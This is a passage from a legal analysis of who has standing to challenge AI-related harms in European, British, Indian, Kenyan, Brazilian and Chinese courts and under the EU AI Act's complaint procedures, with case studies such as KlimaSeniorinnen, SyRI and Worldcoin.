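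An applicant needs victim status, which normally means that the breach has already affected them personally. The court does not accept an *actio popularis*, a suit that an unaffected person brings for the public. People who expect future harm can have victim status only in exceptional cases, and need "reasonable and convincing evidence" that a violation is likely to affect them personally. In 1999 the court rejected an application from residents of Luxembourg who feared pollution from a steelworks. They cited the general risks of making steel from scrap, but did not show that poor precautions made harm to them probable. An application based on the general risks of AI would probably fail for the same reason.

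### *KlimaSeniorinnen*

The European Court of Human Rights made an exception for climate change in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). KlimaSeniorinnen is a Swiss association of more than 2,000 older women, whose average age was 73. The association and four of its members complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change and so exposing them to dangerous heatwaves.

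The judges worried that their usual test for people at risk would cover "virtually anybody", so they set two conditions for individuals and called the threshold "especially high". Climate change must expose the applicant to particularly severe effects, and the applicant must have a pressing need for individual protection because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate. The four women did not qualify because, although heat was more dangerous for them than for most people, none had shown a critical medical condition that precautions available in Switzerland could not relieve.

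The association did qualify. An association can complain about a state's climate policy if it is lawfully established in the country or entitled to act there, if its stated purposes include defending the human rights of the people affected, and if it genuinely represents them. The judges also consider its membership, its activities and how it is run. Unlike an association suing for its members in an American federal court, it does not have to show that any member could have brought the case alone.

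The judges explained this choice as a compromise. Courts would end up making climate policy if almost anyone could complain, but even an obvious government failure might escape review if hardly anyone could. Climate cases are also expensive and technical, and an association can afford them more easily than one pensioner. The judges also relied on "intergenerational burden-sharing", the idea that one generation should not leave an unfair share of the burden to the next. Future generations will suffer the worst effects and have no say in today's decisions, so associations may be one of the few ways to represent their interests.

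Switzerland argued that it was too small to affect the climate alone. The European Court of Human Rights replied that a state is responsible if reasonable measures would have had "a real prospect" of reducing the harm, even without proof that they would have prevented it. This test is much easier to meet than the American redressability requirement, which Hunt failed. Under it, a country that hosts one of several frontier developers could not escape responsibility just by pointing to the others.

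The court found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, partly because it had never set an overall limit on its remaining emissions. It also found that the Swiss courts had denied the association a proper hearing. But the court left Switzerland to choose its own measures, supervised by the Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the member states. KlimaSeniorinnen reported that the committee sent the Swiss government "back to the drawing board" in March 2025. The association, which had first asked the Swiss authorities to act in 2016, described the implementation as still insufficient that September.

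### Is the exception only for climate change?

In *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (January 2025), the European Court of Human Rights held that Italy had violated the right to life of residents who complained about toxic waste, but it refused standing to the associations that had joined them. For decades, criminal groups and others had dumped, buried and burned the waste in a part of southern Italy where about 2.9 million people lived. According to Strasbourg Observers (2025), the court allows a representative to complain for others only if the victims are too vulnerable to do so themselves or if the case concerns climate change. The associations' members could complain in their own names, and some had.

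Opinio Juris' *Not a Leg to Stand On* (2025) argues that *Cannavacciuolo* makes an already narrow precedent even narrower by limiting the reasoning about future generations to climate change and excluding other environmental harm. Hausfeld's *Human Rights Climate Cases* notes that one judge dissented on this point. ClientEarth's *Victim or not* reads the ruling as implying that even widespread pollution with diffuse effects is not a "common concern of humankind", the phrase the court had used for climate change.

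The residents themselves, however, did not have to prove that the waste had caused a particular illness, because living in an officially recognised danger area was enough to show a risk to life. Italy could not excuse its inaction by citing scientific uncertainty about the exact effect on each person. This helps people who live near a hazard, but no comparable area identifies the people at risk from a dangerous AI model.

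Individuals have continued to lose even in climate cases. In October 2025 the court let Greenpeace Nordic and a Norwegian youth organisation challenge Norway's licences for oil exploration, but not the individual young people who had complained with them. It found no violation, although it held that states must properly assess the climate effects of such projects before authorising them. In *Uricchio* and *De Conto*, two other climate complaints, applicants said that fear about the climate had harmed their mental health, but according to Völkerrechtsblog, their medical documents did not link the harm to that fear. Claims based on anxiety about AI would raise the same problem of proof.

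An association concerned about AI would need the court to create a second exception. It could argue that a catastrophe might harm everyone and be irreversible, and that no individual could show greater exposure than anyone else. In 2023, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged in the Bletchley Declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But the judges in *KlimaSeniorinnen* relied on binding climate treaties, years of official scientific reports and deaths that heat had already caused. The evidence of catastrophic risk from AI is more disputed, and the Bletchley Declaration is not binding. After *Cannavacciuolo*, the association would probably fail.

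### The EU courts and the AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. The Commission can demand information from developers, evaluate their models, order them to withdraw a model from the European market and fine them. Someone who thought the Commission had been too lenient would have to go to the EU's courts, where the main rule on standing dates from 1963.

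In 1963 the Court of Justice rejected a claim by Plaumann, a German clementine importer, against the Commission's refusal to let Germany lower its import duty on the fruit. Because the decision was addressed to Germany, Plaumann could challenge it only if it was of "direct and individual concern" to the company. The judges held that individual concern requires some attribute or circumstance that distinguishes the claimant from everyone else. Plaumann didn't meet this requirement, because anybody could import clementines. Under this *Plaumann* test, the more people a decision harms, the less likely it is that any of them can challenge it.

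In *Carvalho* (2021), families from several EU countries, Kenya and Fiji, together with a Sami youth association from Sweden, argued that the EU's target of cutting emissions by 40% by 2030 was too weak. Drought, heat and flooding threatened their farms and other livelihoods. The Court of Justice accepted that climate change affects each person differently, but held that this did not set any of them apart as the *Plaumann* test requires. It also refused to relax the test for claims based on fundamental rights, since almost any claimant could allege a breach of such rights.

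If the Commission ordered OpenAI to withdraw a model, OpenAI could challenge the decision directly in court, because it would be the addressee. If the Commission instead closed its investigation without acting, a citizen who feared the model would lack individual concern, like the families in *Carvalho*. The public therefore does not have the access to court that developers have, and cannot challenge regulation it considers too weak.

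A lawsuit over the Commission's inaction would meet similar obstacles. The EU treaties let a person sue an institution for failing to act, but in practice only if the missing decision would have been addressed to them or concerned them directly and individually. A citizen can sometimes avoid *Plaumann* by suing a national authority and asking the judge to refer a question about EU law to the Court of Justice, but that does not help here. The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models itself, so there is usually no national decision to challenge, and the Court held in 1996 that national judges cannot ask it to rule on an EU institution's failure to act.

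Anyone living in the EU can ask the Commission for documents and can challenge a refusal in court, because the refusal is addressed to them. A campaigner could request the AI Office's correspondence with a developer, although the Commission can withhold commercial secrets. Environmental groups have broader rights because of the Aarhus Convention. They can ask an EU institution to reconsider an act or omission that breaches environmental law, and go to court if they disagree with the reply. EU legislators could give AI safety groups the same right without changing the treaties.

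The judges could also change the test themselves. *The End of Plaumann in Climate Litigation* identified two appeals, then pending, as opportunities to do so. In one of them, *Medel*, associations of European judges challenged the release of EU money to Poland despite doubts about the independence of Polish courts. But the Court of Justice has kept the test for more than sixty years, despite repeated criticism from its own advisers.

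### National courts and the SyRI case

National courts can be much more open to associations. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined records on work, taxes, housing, debts and benefits to identify people who might be committing fraud. The government had used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. A group of privacy and human rights organisations sued, with support from a trade union. Dutch law let them sue on the public's behalf because protecting such rights was one of their stated purposes, so they did not need to find someone SyRI had wrongly flagged. That would have been hard, because the government did not tell people it had flagged them.

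The government refused to disclose how SyRI calculated risk, arguing that disclosure would lead people to adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges held that without this information nobody could check whether the system discriminated, and that the law behind SyRI therefore violated the right to private life in the European Convention. The government did not appeal, but it remained free to match data in a more transparent way.

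The organisations probably could not have taken the same case to Strasbourg, because SyRI had not violated their own privacy. They succeeded by combining a Convention right with the more generous Dutch rule on standing. English law prevents this because the Human Rights Act 1998 lets claimants rely on Convention rights only if they would have victim status in Strasbourg.

For other kinds of unlawfulness, England is almost as open as the Netherlands. A claimant in judicial review needs a "sufficient interest" in the matter. In 1994 the High Court found that the World Development Movement, a campaign group, had one when it challenged £234 million of British aid for a dam in Malaysia. The judges considered the issue's importance, the group's expertise, and whether anyone else was likely to sue. They ruled the aid unlawful because the dam was economically unsound. In 2022, however, the High Court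 held that the Good Law Project, which campaigns on many subjects, could not use its broadly worded aims to challenge whatever it liked.

In Britain, one such case led the Home Office to stop using software that graded visa applicants red, amber or green, partly by nationality. A charity for immigrants sought judicial review in 2020 with help from Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on technology. The Home Office withdrew the software before the hearing, so no judge ruled on whether it was lawful.

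### British data centres

Companies do not need official permission to train a model in Britain, but they do need planning permission for a data centre, which gives campaigners a public decision to challenge. The first such case concerned a 90-megawatt data centre on a former landfill site at Iver in Buckinghamshire. The local council refused permission, but the government overruled it in July 2025. Foxglove and the environmental charity Global Action Plan then challenged the approval through a "planning statutory review", according to Global Action Plan (2025). To have standing in this procedure, a claimant must be a "person aggrieved", which in planning law usually includes people and groups who objected earlier.

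The government conceded the case in January 2026. It admitted a "serious logical error" and agreed that the court should quash the permission, according to Foxglove's *UK Government admits “serious error” in forcing through hyperscale data centre* (2026). The claimants' solicitor said that nothing had bound the developer to the renewable energy measures it had promised. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Government concedes judicial review over “serious logical error” in data centre approval*, the government accepted that it had given inadequate reasons for not requiring an environmental impact assessment. The government did not concede that it had to count the emissions from running the computers, the point that would matter most for other data centres.

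The developer, Greystoke, kept fighting until April, when it agreed to make the measures binding through a contract with the council. Global Action Plan's *Landmark data centre case sets precedent for binding environmental protections* (2026) calls this a precedent. The concession may influence other developers, but it does not bind any court, and people in Iver still face a data centre they do not want.

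Foxglove is now preparing a second case, over two data centre buildings at Houghton Regis in Bedfordshire that Amazon is expected to use. Central Bedfordshire Council approved them on 27 October 2026 without a formal environmental impact assessment, according to Business Quarter's *Data centre planning faces emissions challenge* (2026). Foxglove argues that the council did not properly examine the greenhouse gas emissions, and the council stands by its decision. Campaigners in Ireland have had less success. In October the Irish Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal over a data centre in County Clare, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court rejects application to appeal plan for data centre in Ennis* (2026).

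These cases concern electricity, water and emissions, like the NAACP's suit over xAI's turbines. If campaigners wanted to use such cases to make a council consider what the computers will do, their best argument would come from *Finch* (2024). The UK Supreme Court held there that a council approving an oil well had to assess the emissions from burning the oil, not just from extracting it. By analogy, a council approving a data centre would have to assess the dangers of the models that a company trains there. But the majority in *Finch* stressed that people would inevitably burn the oil, and contrasted oil with steel, which manufacturers can turn into so many things that nobody can predict the emissions. A data centre is much more like steel, because its owner can run almost any software there.

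A planning case can still delay a company. Greystoke's project spent most of a year in litigation. An organisation that brings an environmental claim in England can also limit what it must pay if it loses, normally to £10,000. But a developer that lost one site could train its model at another.

### The test cases in Europe

In case A, where a scoring system costs millions of people a little money each, associations could use the Dutch and English routes only if a public body ran the system or relied on its scores. SyRI is a close precedent for that situation because the organisations did not have to prove individual losses. The Strasbourg court would be less useful, because people who know about an overcharge can complain for themselves, so an association would have no standing. The court can also reject complaints from people who have not suffered a "significant disadvantage", and a loss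 of $20 a year would rarely qualify.

In case B, the model with a small chance of causing mass harm, an association would have to complain that a state had failed to regulate the developer. A state is normally responsible only to people on its own territory, so on the day it decided *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Strasbourg court rejected a complaint by young Portuguese people against 32 other countries. Someone in London could complain that Britain had not controlled Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but someone in Lisbon could not. Nobody could complain about the United States, which is not a party to the Convention. The court can order urgent temporary measures, but it does so mostly to stop deportations. An ordinary case takes years, and the developer would probably have replaced the model several times before the judgment.

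Dutch law gives associations a rare way to sue a company directly. In 2021, at the request of an environmental group, a court in The Hague ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions by 45%. An appeal court overturned the order in 2024 because it could not settle on a percentage for one company, but it agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions. An association could argue that a frontier developer has a similar duty to limit catastrophic risk. It would have to connect the developer to the Netherlands, which was easy with Shell because its headquarters were there at the time. It would also have to tell the judge how much risk is too much, and AI has no agreed figure comparable to an emissions target.

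Case C, where the main losses fall on people not yet born, comes closest to the reasoning in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. If a government gave AI systems control of essential institutions, an association could argue that the decision was irreversible and that those who would suffer most had no say in it. Germany's Constitutional Court accepted a related argument about climate policy in *Neubauer* (2021). But the Strasbourg judges spoke of protecting individuals "within their jurisdiction", and people born after 2100 are not yet within any state's jurisdiction. The association would do better to represent today's children, who will live into the period of greatest danger.

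British judges have been willing to let people sue on behalf of those who cannot. In a 2012 case about a road near Aberdeen, Lord Hope gave the example of an osprey whose flight path crosses a proposed wind farm. He reasoned that somebody must be able to speak for the bird because it cannot go to court itself. An organisation that had long worked for future generations could argue that it should be allowed to speak for them too. It would still have to show that the government had broken an existing law by handing over control.

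## Public interest litigation in Asia, Africa and the Americas

The Dutch organisations that stopped SyRI did not have to find anyone the system had wrongly flagged. India, Kenya, South Africa and Canada also let people bring some constitutional cases on behalf of the public without having been harmed themselves. Brazil and China instead authorise particular bodies to sue over harm to the public. Lawyers call all of this public interest litigation. The six countries differ in who may sue and in whether the defendant can be a company or only the state.

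### India's petitions

In 1979 a lawyer asked India's Supreme Court to help prisoners in Bihar, some of whom had been awaiting trial for longer than the maximum sentence for their alleged crimes. They were too poor to sue, and few knew they could. The court ordered releases, and two years later, in *S. P. Gupta v. Union of India*, it ruled that anyone acting in good faith may sue on behalf of people whom poverty or disability keeps out of court, and that anyone with a sufficient interest may sue over an injury to the public. Judges have also treated letters as petitions.

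Indian courts have used public interest petitions to control dangerous private technology. In 1986, after a gas leak at a chemical complex in Delhi, the Supreme Court let a chlorine plant there reopen only on conditions that included regular expert inspections.

Narendra Kumar Goswami cited that case in a 2025 petition about deepfakes, after fake videos of an army officer, Colonel Sofiya Qureshi, had spread online. The Supreme Court of India (2025) recorded that he wanted platforms to remove deepfakes within 24 hours, AI platforms to be audited quarterly, and a national AI authority to be set up with a retired judge as chair. On 16 May the court declined to hear the petition and told him to try the Delhi High Court, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court declines to entertain PIL to curb deepfake videos*.

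Another petitioner, Aarati Sah, asked for a national authority to license powerful AI models, which could have addressed case B, the model with a small chance of causing mass harm. The Daily Guardian's *Policing Deepfakes* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court closed her case on 4 December 2025 because the government had published draft rules. The Law Advice's *Supreme Court Closes PIL On AI Misuse* reports that the judges thought further interference unnecessary. But the draft mainly required platforms to label AI-generated content and did not cover model licensing, so the court's reason for closing the case did not apply to that part of the petition.

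In August 2026, the Supreme Court twice more referred petitioners' proposals on AI to the government. It first told the government to consider a proposal for blocking illegal content, including AI-generated images of people who had not consented (Jain, 2026, *Supreme Court Directs Union To Consider Plea Seeking Mechanism*). Two days later, it declined to write guidelines for the government's own use of AI in welfare, policing and surveillance. The judges considered this a matter of policy and again asked the government to look at the petitioner's proposals (Shrivastava, 2026, *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use*).

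India's high courts have been somewhat more active than its Supreme Court. A Delhi High Court order sets out the tasks of a government advisory group on AI, which include drafting regulations and designing ways to test and certify systems. According to SCC Online, the Gujarat High Court told online platforms to explain how they apply existing law to AI-generated videos. The Punjab and Haryana High Court has asked Google, Meta and X to respond to a similar petition. These orders require the companies to answer, but not to change their products.

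The petitions to India's Supreme Court failed because the judges left the decisions to the government, not because the petitioners lacked standing. An American judge might have dismissed them because the petitioners had no injury of their own.

### Kenya and the Worldcoin judgment

Article 22 of Kenya's 2010 Constitution lets anyone acting in the public interest sue over an actual or threatened breach of a constitutional right. Article 258 extends this to the rest of the Constitution.

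The Katiba Institute, which campaigns on constitutional rights, and four other Kenyan organisations used these rules against Worldcoin, a project that Sam Altman co-founded. Worldcoin scans people's irises so that they can later prove online that they are human and not an AI system. In 2023 hundreds of Kenyans queued in Nairobi to be scanned by its device, the Orb, in return for cryptocurrency worth about $50. The five organisations sued the American and German companies behind the project, two offshore entities and a Kenyan agent.

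In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), the companies argued that the groups suing them lacked standing and should have complained to the data protection regulator first. Justice Roselyne Aburili of the High Court of Kenya rejected both arguments. Under Kenyan law, only people whose data a company holds can complain to the regulator, so the groups could not. Their lack of injury helped them, because someone whose eyes had been scanned by the companies' Orb might have had to go to the regulator before suing.

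Aburili found that the companies had not carried out a proper data protection impact assessment and that people offered cryptocurrency had not freely consented. She barred the companies from collecting more data until they corrected this, and gave them seven days to delete what they had already collected, under the regulator's supervision. The regulator confirmed the deletion on 20 January 2026, more than eight months after the judgment, according to The Star's *Institute welcomes deletion of unlawful data by Worldcoin*.

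The court secured compliance that the regulator had not managed to secure alone. The regulator had told the companies to restrict their processing, but Aburili found that they had carried on. In September 2023 the regulator also held two of them liable for breaching privacy, but Worldcoin ignored the finding, according to CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. The Katiba Institute nevertheless credited the regulator with making sure that the companies obeyed the court's judgment.

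### South Africa and Canada

Section 38 of South Africa's Constitution also lets anyone acting in the public interest sue over an infringed or threatened right. In *Ferreira v. Levin* (1996), Justice Kate O'Regan suggested that judges ask whether there is another reasonable way to bring the challenge, whether the order sought is general and forward-looking, and whether the people it would affect have had a chance to be heard. A challenge to a catastrophic risk would do well on the first two points, because no victim exists yet and the order would concern the future. People who bring a constitutional case against the state in good faith and lose usually do not have to pay its legal costs. No South African court appears to have used section 38 to rule on the dangers of an AI model.

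Canadian judges have discretion to grant public interest standing. The Supreme Court restated the test in 2012, when it let a society of sex workers in Vancouver challenge the prostitution laws. The judge considers whether the case raises a serious issue, whether the claimant has a genuine interest in it, and whether the suit is a reasonable and effective way to bring the issue to court. The society's members had been afraid to sue in their own names. In 1992, the court had denied standing to a council of churches that wanted to challenge refugee law, because refugees could bring the case themselves.

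A Canadian group might be allowed to challenge a secret government scoring system in court, since the people it scores would not know that they had a claim. But Canada's Charter of Rights binds only governments, so the group could use it against a welfare agency that bought the system but not against the private company that built it.

### Brazil's diffuse rights

Brazil's 1990 consumer code recognises diffuse rights, which are indivisible and belong to a group whose members cannot be listed, such as everyone exposed to a misleading advertisement. Prosecutors, public defenders, government bodies and associations at least a year old can sue companies or the state to protect these rights through a public civil action, a procedure created by a 1985 law.

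In Brazil, damages for harm to a diffuse right go to a public fund, so a judge can set damages for what Smuha calls societal harm without adding up individual losses.

The federal government used this procedure to seek an urgent order against Meta's Brazilian company over fraudulent advertisements that used manipulated images (Advocacia-Geral da União, *Ação Civil Pública*). Federal prosecutors sued the same company separately under the same law (Ministério Público Federal, *Ação Civil Pública*, 2026). The order the government requested could change what Meta publishes in Brazil without changing how it develops AI.

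Brazilian prosecutors often try to get a company to change its behaviour before suing, as they did with the chatbot Grok. Tech Policy Press' *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes* cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok generated more than 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December 2025, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The consumer institute Idec and several politicians asked federal prosecutors to investigate. Idec also complained to the data protection authority, the ANPD, whose own tests of the platform had already found problems.

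Brazilian prosecutors, the data protection authority (ANPD) and the national consumer secretariat jointly recommended that X immediately stop Grok from producing sexualised images of children. They cited "diffuse, collective" rights and the dignity of the people shown (Agência Brasil, 2026). In the recommendation, published on gov.br, they noted that any user of X could see the images. It was not a court order. Tech Policy Press reports that the problem persisted after more than a month of correspondence, and that the authorities then required technical safeguards and threatened daily fines.

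### China's procurators

In China, state prosecutors called procurators bring most public interest cases. The system is about a decade old. *China fortifies public interest mechanism* (China Daily, 2025) describes the first draft of a comprehensive law for it. The legislature adopted the final version on 6 November 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (full text in Xinhua, *中华人民共和国检察公益诉讼法*, 2026).

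The law has separate procedures for government agencies and for private defendants. If an agency's unlawful act or inaction has harmed the public, the procurators must first recommend a correction and set a deadline. If the agency does not comply, they must sue, and the court can cancel its decision or order it to do its duty. Procurators can also ask a court to order a company or individual to stop harmful conduct, remove a danger or pay damages. They must first give any other body entitled to sue 30 days to do so, and they do not open a civil case if pressing an agency to act would solve the problem.

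Chinese procurators press agencies much more often than they pursue civil cases, at least in environmental matters. Xinhua's *China's top procuratorate vows high-quality case handling* (2026) reports that they had handled 61,000 administrative and 12,000 civil environmental cases since 2025.

Members of the public can send information to procurators, who must deal with it promptly, but the law gives the public no right to sue if the procurators do nothing. AI is not one of the listed fields. The closest are telecom and online fraud, monopolies, the protection of children and other groups, and unlawful handling of many people's personal data.

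The AI cases so far concern personal data. In 2023 procurators in Xiaoshan, a district of Hangzhou, sued a man named Yu in what the newspaper 海峡都市报 (2024) called the country's first public interest case over AI face-swapping. Yu had put people's faces into pornographic videos and sold them. According to the OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used to Create and Distribute Illicit Videos* (2023), he also took custom orders and sold the software and tutorials. The procurators gave notice on 14 April and sued on 9 June after no other body came forward. The Hangzhou Internet Court heard the case on 28 July and ruled against him.

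In an earlier case in Guangzhou, the defendants had sold personal information and used AI to make videos that could fool facial recognition checks, according to BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users*. They also received prison sentences and fines. *大规模个人信息侵权中非物质性损害的要件认定及救济导向* (段 and 谭, 2024), a paper from the Guangzhou Internet Court, explains how the judges treated non-financial harm. Defendants are liable if the harm is significant and objective and if their conduct caused a risk that the data would leak. They can reduce what they owe by taking steps to remedy the harm. This approach is more generous to victims than *TransUnion*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court refused damages to people whose files contained false terrorist alerts that nobody outside the company had seen.

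Yu and the Guangzhou defendants misused AI tools, and neither case restricted a company that develops AI models. Procurators have begun to look at wider uses of technology. One of the six model cases their national office published in January 2026 concerns facial recognition in residential areas, according to MLex's *China's top prosecutor highlights landmark public-interest cases on data protection* (2026). But procurators are part of a state led by the Communist Party, so they are unlikely to challenge national AI policy.

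### Who can sue a company

| Country | Who may sue for the public | Can they sue a private company? |
|---|---|---|
| India | Anyone acting in good faith | Sometimes, though judges usually direct the state to act |
| Kenya | Anyone | Yes, over constitutional rights |
| South Africa | Anyone | Yes, if the right can sensibly bind a private party |
| Canada | Anyone whom the judge accepts | Not under the Charter |
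| Brazil | Prosecutors, other public bodies, qualifying associations | Yes |
| China | Procurators and a few other bodies | Yes, in the listed fields |

Kenya combines the widest access to court with the power to hold companies to account. In Aburili, the court held that a private company can face judicial review if it violates constitutional rights. India's Supreme Court moved in the same direction in 2023, when it held that people can enforce the right to life against private parties as well as the state, but Indian petitioners still mostly ask judges to make the government regulate.

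### Objections to open standing

If anyone can sue, courts may fill up with weak cases. India's Supreme Court has more than 80,000 cases waiting, and critics call some public interest suits "publicity interest litigation". In 2010 the court told judges to check petitioners' credentials and to impose heavy costs on people who abuse the procedure. In 2021 the Delhi High Court dismissed a lawsuit in which the actor Juhi Chawla and two others tried to stop 5G until the government showed it was safe. The judge called the suit a bid for publicity and ordered them to pay 2 million rupees, which the court later cut to 200,000. Such penalties discourage frivolous suits, but they could also deter someone with good evidence about a danger that most people still doubt.

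A second worry is that judges will make policy, which was Scalia's objection in the United States. Indian judges have usually answered that they step in only until the legislature acts. In 1997 the Supreme Court wrote binding rules on sexual harassment at work, which applied until Parliament passed a law in 2013. The Court could have relied on that precedent in the AI petitions but chose not to. China's new law forbids procurators to take over an agency's work, which is one reason they must send a recommendation first.

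Defendants may also ignore an order, so Indian judges sometimes keep a case open for years and call officials back to report. In 1998 the Supreme Court ordered all of Delhi's buses to switch to natural gas by 2001. The city missed the deadline, but the court imposed fines, and the last diesel buses left service in late 2002. Checking whether an AI developer has made its model safe would take much more expertise than checking what fuel a bus uses.

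### Can a distant court change how companies develop AI?

Most leading AI developers are in the United States or China, so courts elsewhere mainly control what companies do locally. Worldcoin had a Kenyan agent and Kenyan lawyers, who took part in the case for a long time before objecting to how the groups had served the court papers. A developer with no staff or assets in Kenya could ignore a similar judgment, and an American court might refuse to enforce it.

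A court has more influence over a company when it can block access to a large market. In 2024 a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X nationwide for more than five weeks, until the company named a local representative, removed accounts as ordered and paid its fines. That dispute arose from a criminal investigation, but a judge in a public civil action could also threaten to cut a company off from its Brazilian customers.

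A court far from a developer's home country can also restrict what the developer takes from the court's own country. The deletion order in Kenya removed data that Worldcoin had already collected. In July 2024, without a lawsuit, Brazil's data protection regulator, the ANPD, stopped Meta from training AI on Brazilians' posts. It let Meta resume about two months later, after the company agreed to inform users better and make objecting easier. Meta could keep training on other countries' data in the meantime. Workers in Nairobi have labelled training data for foreign AI companies, including OpenAI. A Kenyan judge could set conditions for that work, but the companies could move it elsewhere.

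In a pending Kenyan case, two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute want Meta to change how Facebook's algorithm promotes posts. They say the algorithm spread hatred during Ethiopia's civil war. The High Court ruled in April 2025 that it could hear the case. Even if the petitioners win, Meta might be able to comply by changing the algorithm only in the region.

Local orders work best when the harm is also local. Banning the Orb in Kenya protects Kenyans from it, but banning a model that could help someone make a disease would protect them much less, because someone abroad could still use the model and start an epidemic that reaches Nairobi.

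China's new law covers foreign organisations and individuals that harm the country's interests. China Daily's *Revised draft law to secure natl interests* (2026) reports that lawmakers wanted more legal tools for disputes involving foreigners. Procurators might use it against an American developer whose AI agents broke into Chinese computers, but a judgment would have little effect on a company with no business or assets in China.

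### The test cases under these rules

In case A, where a scoring system overcharges five million people, the most direct route is in Brazil, where prosecutors or a consumer association could sue the company for refunds and an order to stop. Chinese procurators would also have a good case, because China's data protection law forbids companies from using automated decisions to charge people unreasonably different prices. Kenyan and South African groups would have to show that the scores violated a constitutional right, such as equality or privacy. Canadian groups could use the Charter only if a public body ran the system.

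Case B fits the wording of the Kenyan and South African constitutions unusually well because both cover threatened breaches of rights. The groups would still need evidence that the model threatened people's lives, and a judge could probably do no more than keep the model out of the country. If a developer worked in India, the groups could ask for expert inspections like those at the Delhi chlorine plant, but the Supreme Court's record on AI suggests that it would refer them to a ministry. The Chinese law is less suitable because it repeatedly refers to conduct that harms the public interest, although procurators can ask a court to remove a danger. In cases against agencies, the harm must already have occurred.

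In case C, the main losses fall on people not yet born, but a living claimant can sue in the public interest without sharing those losses. For example, if the Kenyan government gave AI systems permanent control of an essential service, any Kenyan could ask a court whether the Constitution allowed it. The court could stop the government before the change became irreversible, but only if the decision breached a right or another constitutional rule. Courts in the Philippines and Colombia have gone further and accepted claims made in the name of future generations.

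## Complaints to regulators, ombudsmen and equality bodies

After a consumer institute and several politicians complained about sexualised images that Grok had generated, Brazilian officials acted without anyone having to sue. Complainants ask a public body to use its own powers. Complaining costs little, and complainants usually need not have suffered harm. But officials decide whether to investigate and when to stop, and the complainant often cannot appeal.

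### Complaints under the EU's AI Act

Each EU country must appoint at least one market surveillance authority, an agency that checks whether products on sale comply with the law. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to the relevant authority.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, replaces the national authorities for some products. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, it supervises most products, such as ChatGPT, whose maker also developed the general-purpose model inside them. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

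The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* is an online form for complaints about these products. Complainants must give their names and the country where the incident happened. They cannot use the form for breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models. A member of the public can therefore complain about ChatGPT but not about the model inside it. This matters most in case B, the model with a small chance of causing mass harm, because the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks" is in Article 55.

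Complainants get little in return. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the amended wording of Article 85, which requires authorities to take complaints "into account" in their work but sets no deadline and gives complainants no right to a decision. Any fine goes into public funds.

National authorities have a stronger position. If one has good reason to suspect that a product under the AI Office's supervision breaks the Act, it can ask the Office to intervene. The Office must answer within four months and give reasons if it refuses. Someone whose complaint led to no action could try to persuade a national authority to make that request, if there is one to approach. In April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed a contact point for only eight of the 27 member states, although the deadline for appointing authorities had passed in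 August 2025.

Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, demand documents about an AI system if they need them for their work. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* shows that an amendment widened this power, which previously covered only the use of certain high-risk systems. It now covers anything that a market surveillance authority holds under the Act, and the authority must get missing documents from the company where necessary. If the documents do not settle whether a high-risk system has violated someone's rights, the body can ask the authority to organise a technical test. A rights body with these powers might have found out without a lawsuit how SyRI calculated risk.

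### Who can raise the alarm about a model

Article 89 lets companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model ("downstream providers") complain about the model's developer. A firm that sells medical software built on Claude, for example, could complain that Anthropic had not properly assessed the model's risks. The European Commission asks such firms to explain why they qualify and to support their allegations (*Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026).

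Few firms will want to accuse a supplier they depend on. They cannot complain anonymously, and PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the developer can see the file when defending itself.

A safety charity might be able to complain under Article 89 by releasing a simple app built on the model it worries about. The Act's definition of a provider includes organisations that offer an AI system free of charge, and doesn't obviously exclude a charity. Nobody appears to have tried this, and the AI Office might reject it as a way around the limit on who may complain.

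People who work for a developer can report it anonymously through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. Contractors, shareholders and board members can use it too (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). These insiders may know about a dangerous test months before any customer or regulator does. European law would probably do little to protect an employee in San Francisco from retaliation, who would have to rely on American laws such as SB 53.

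Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. The panel needs only "reason to suspect" that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, a far lower bar than the "certainly impending" injury that American federal courts have demanded. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* says that a majority of the panel must agree to send the alert. The European Commission has recruited 60 experts for the panel, according to its *AI Act Scientific Panel*.

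The AI Office then has two weeks to process the alert, but it can close the matter without taking measures, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts*. Members of the public cannot request an alert, though they can send evidence to the scientists.

All these provisions have applied since 2 August 2026. But a complainant has to allege a breach, and the main duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring start only in December 2027. Until then, a borrower would have to allege a breach of one of the Act's bans, such as the ban on some forms of social scoring. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

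### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office quickly began to use its new powers, sending its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

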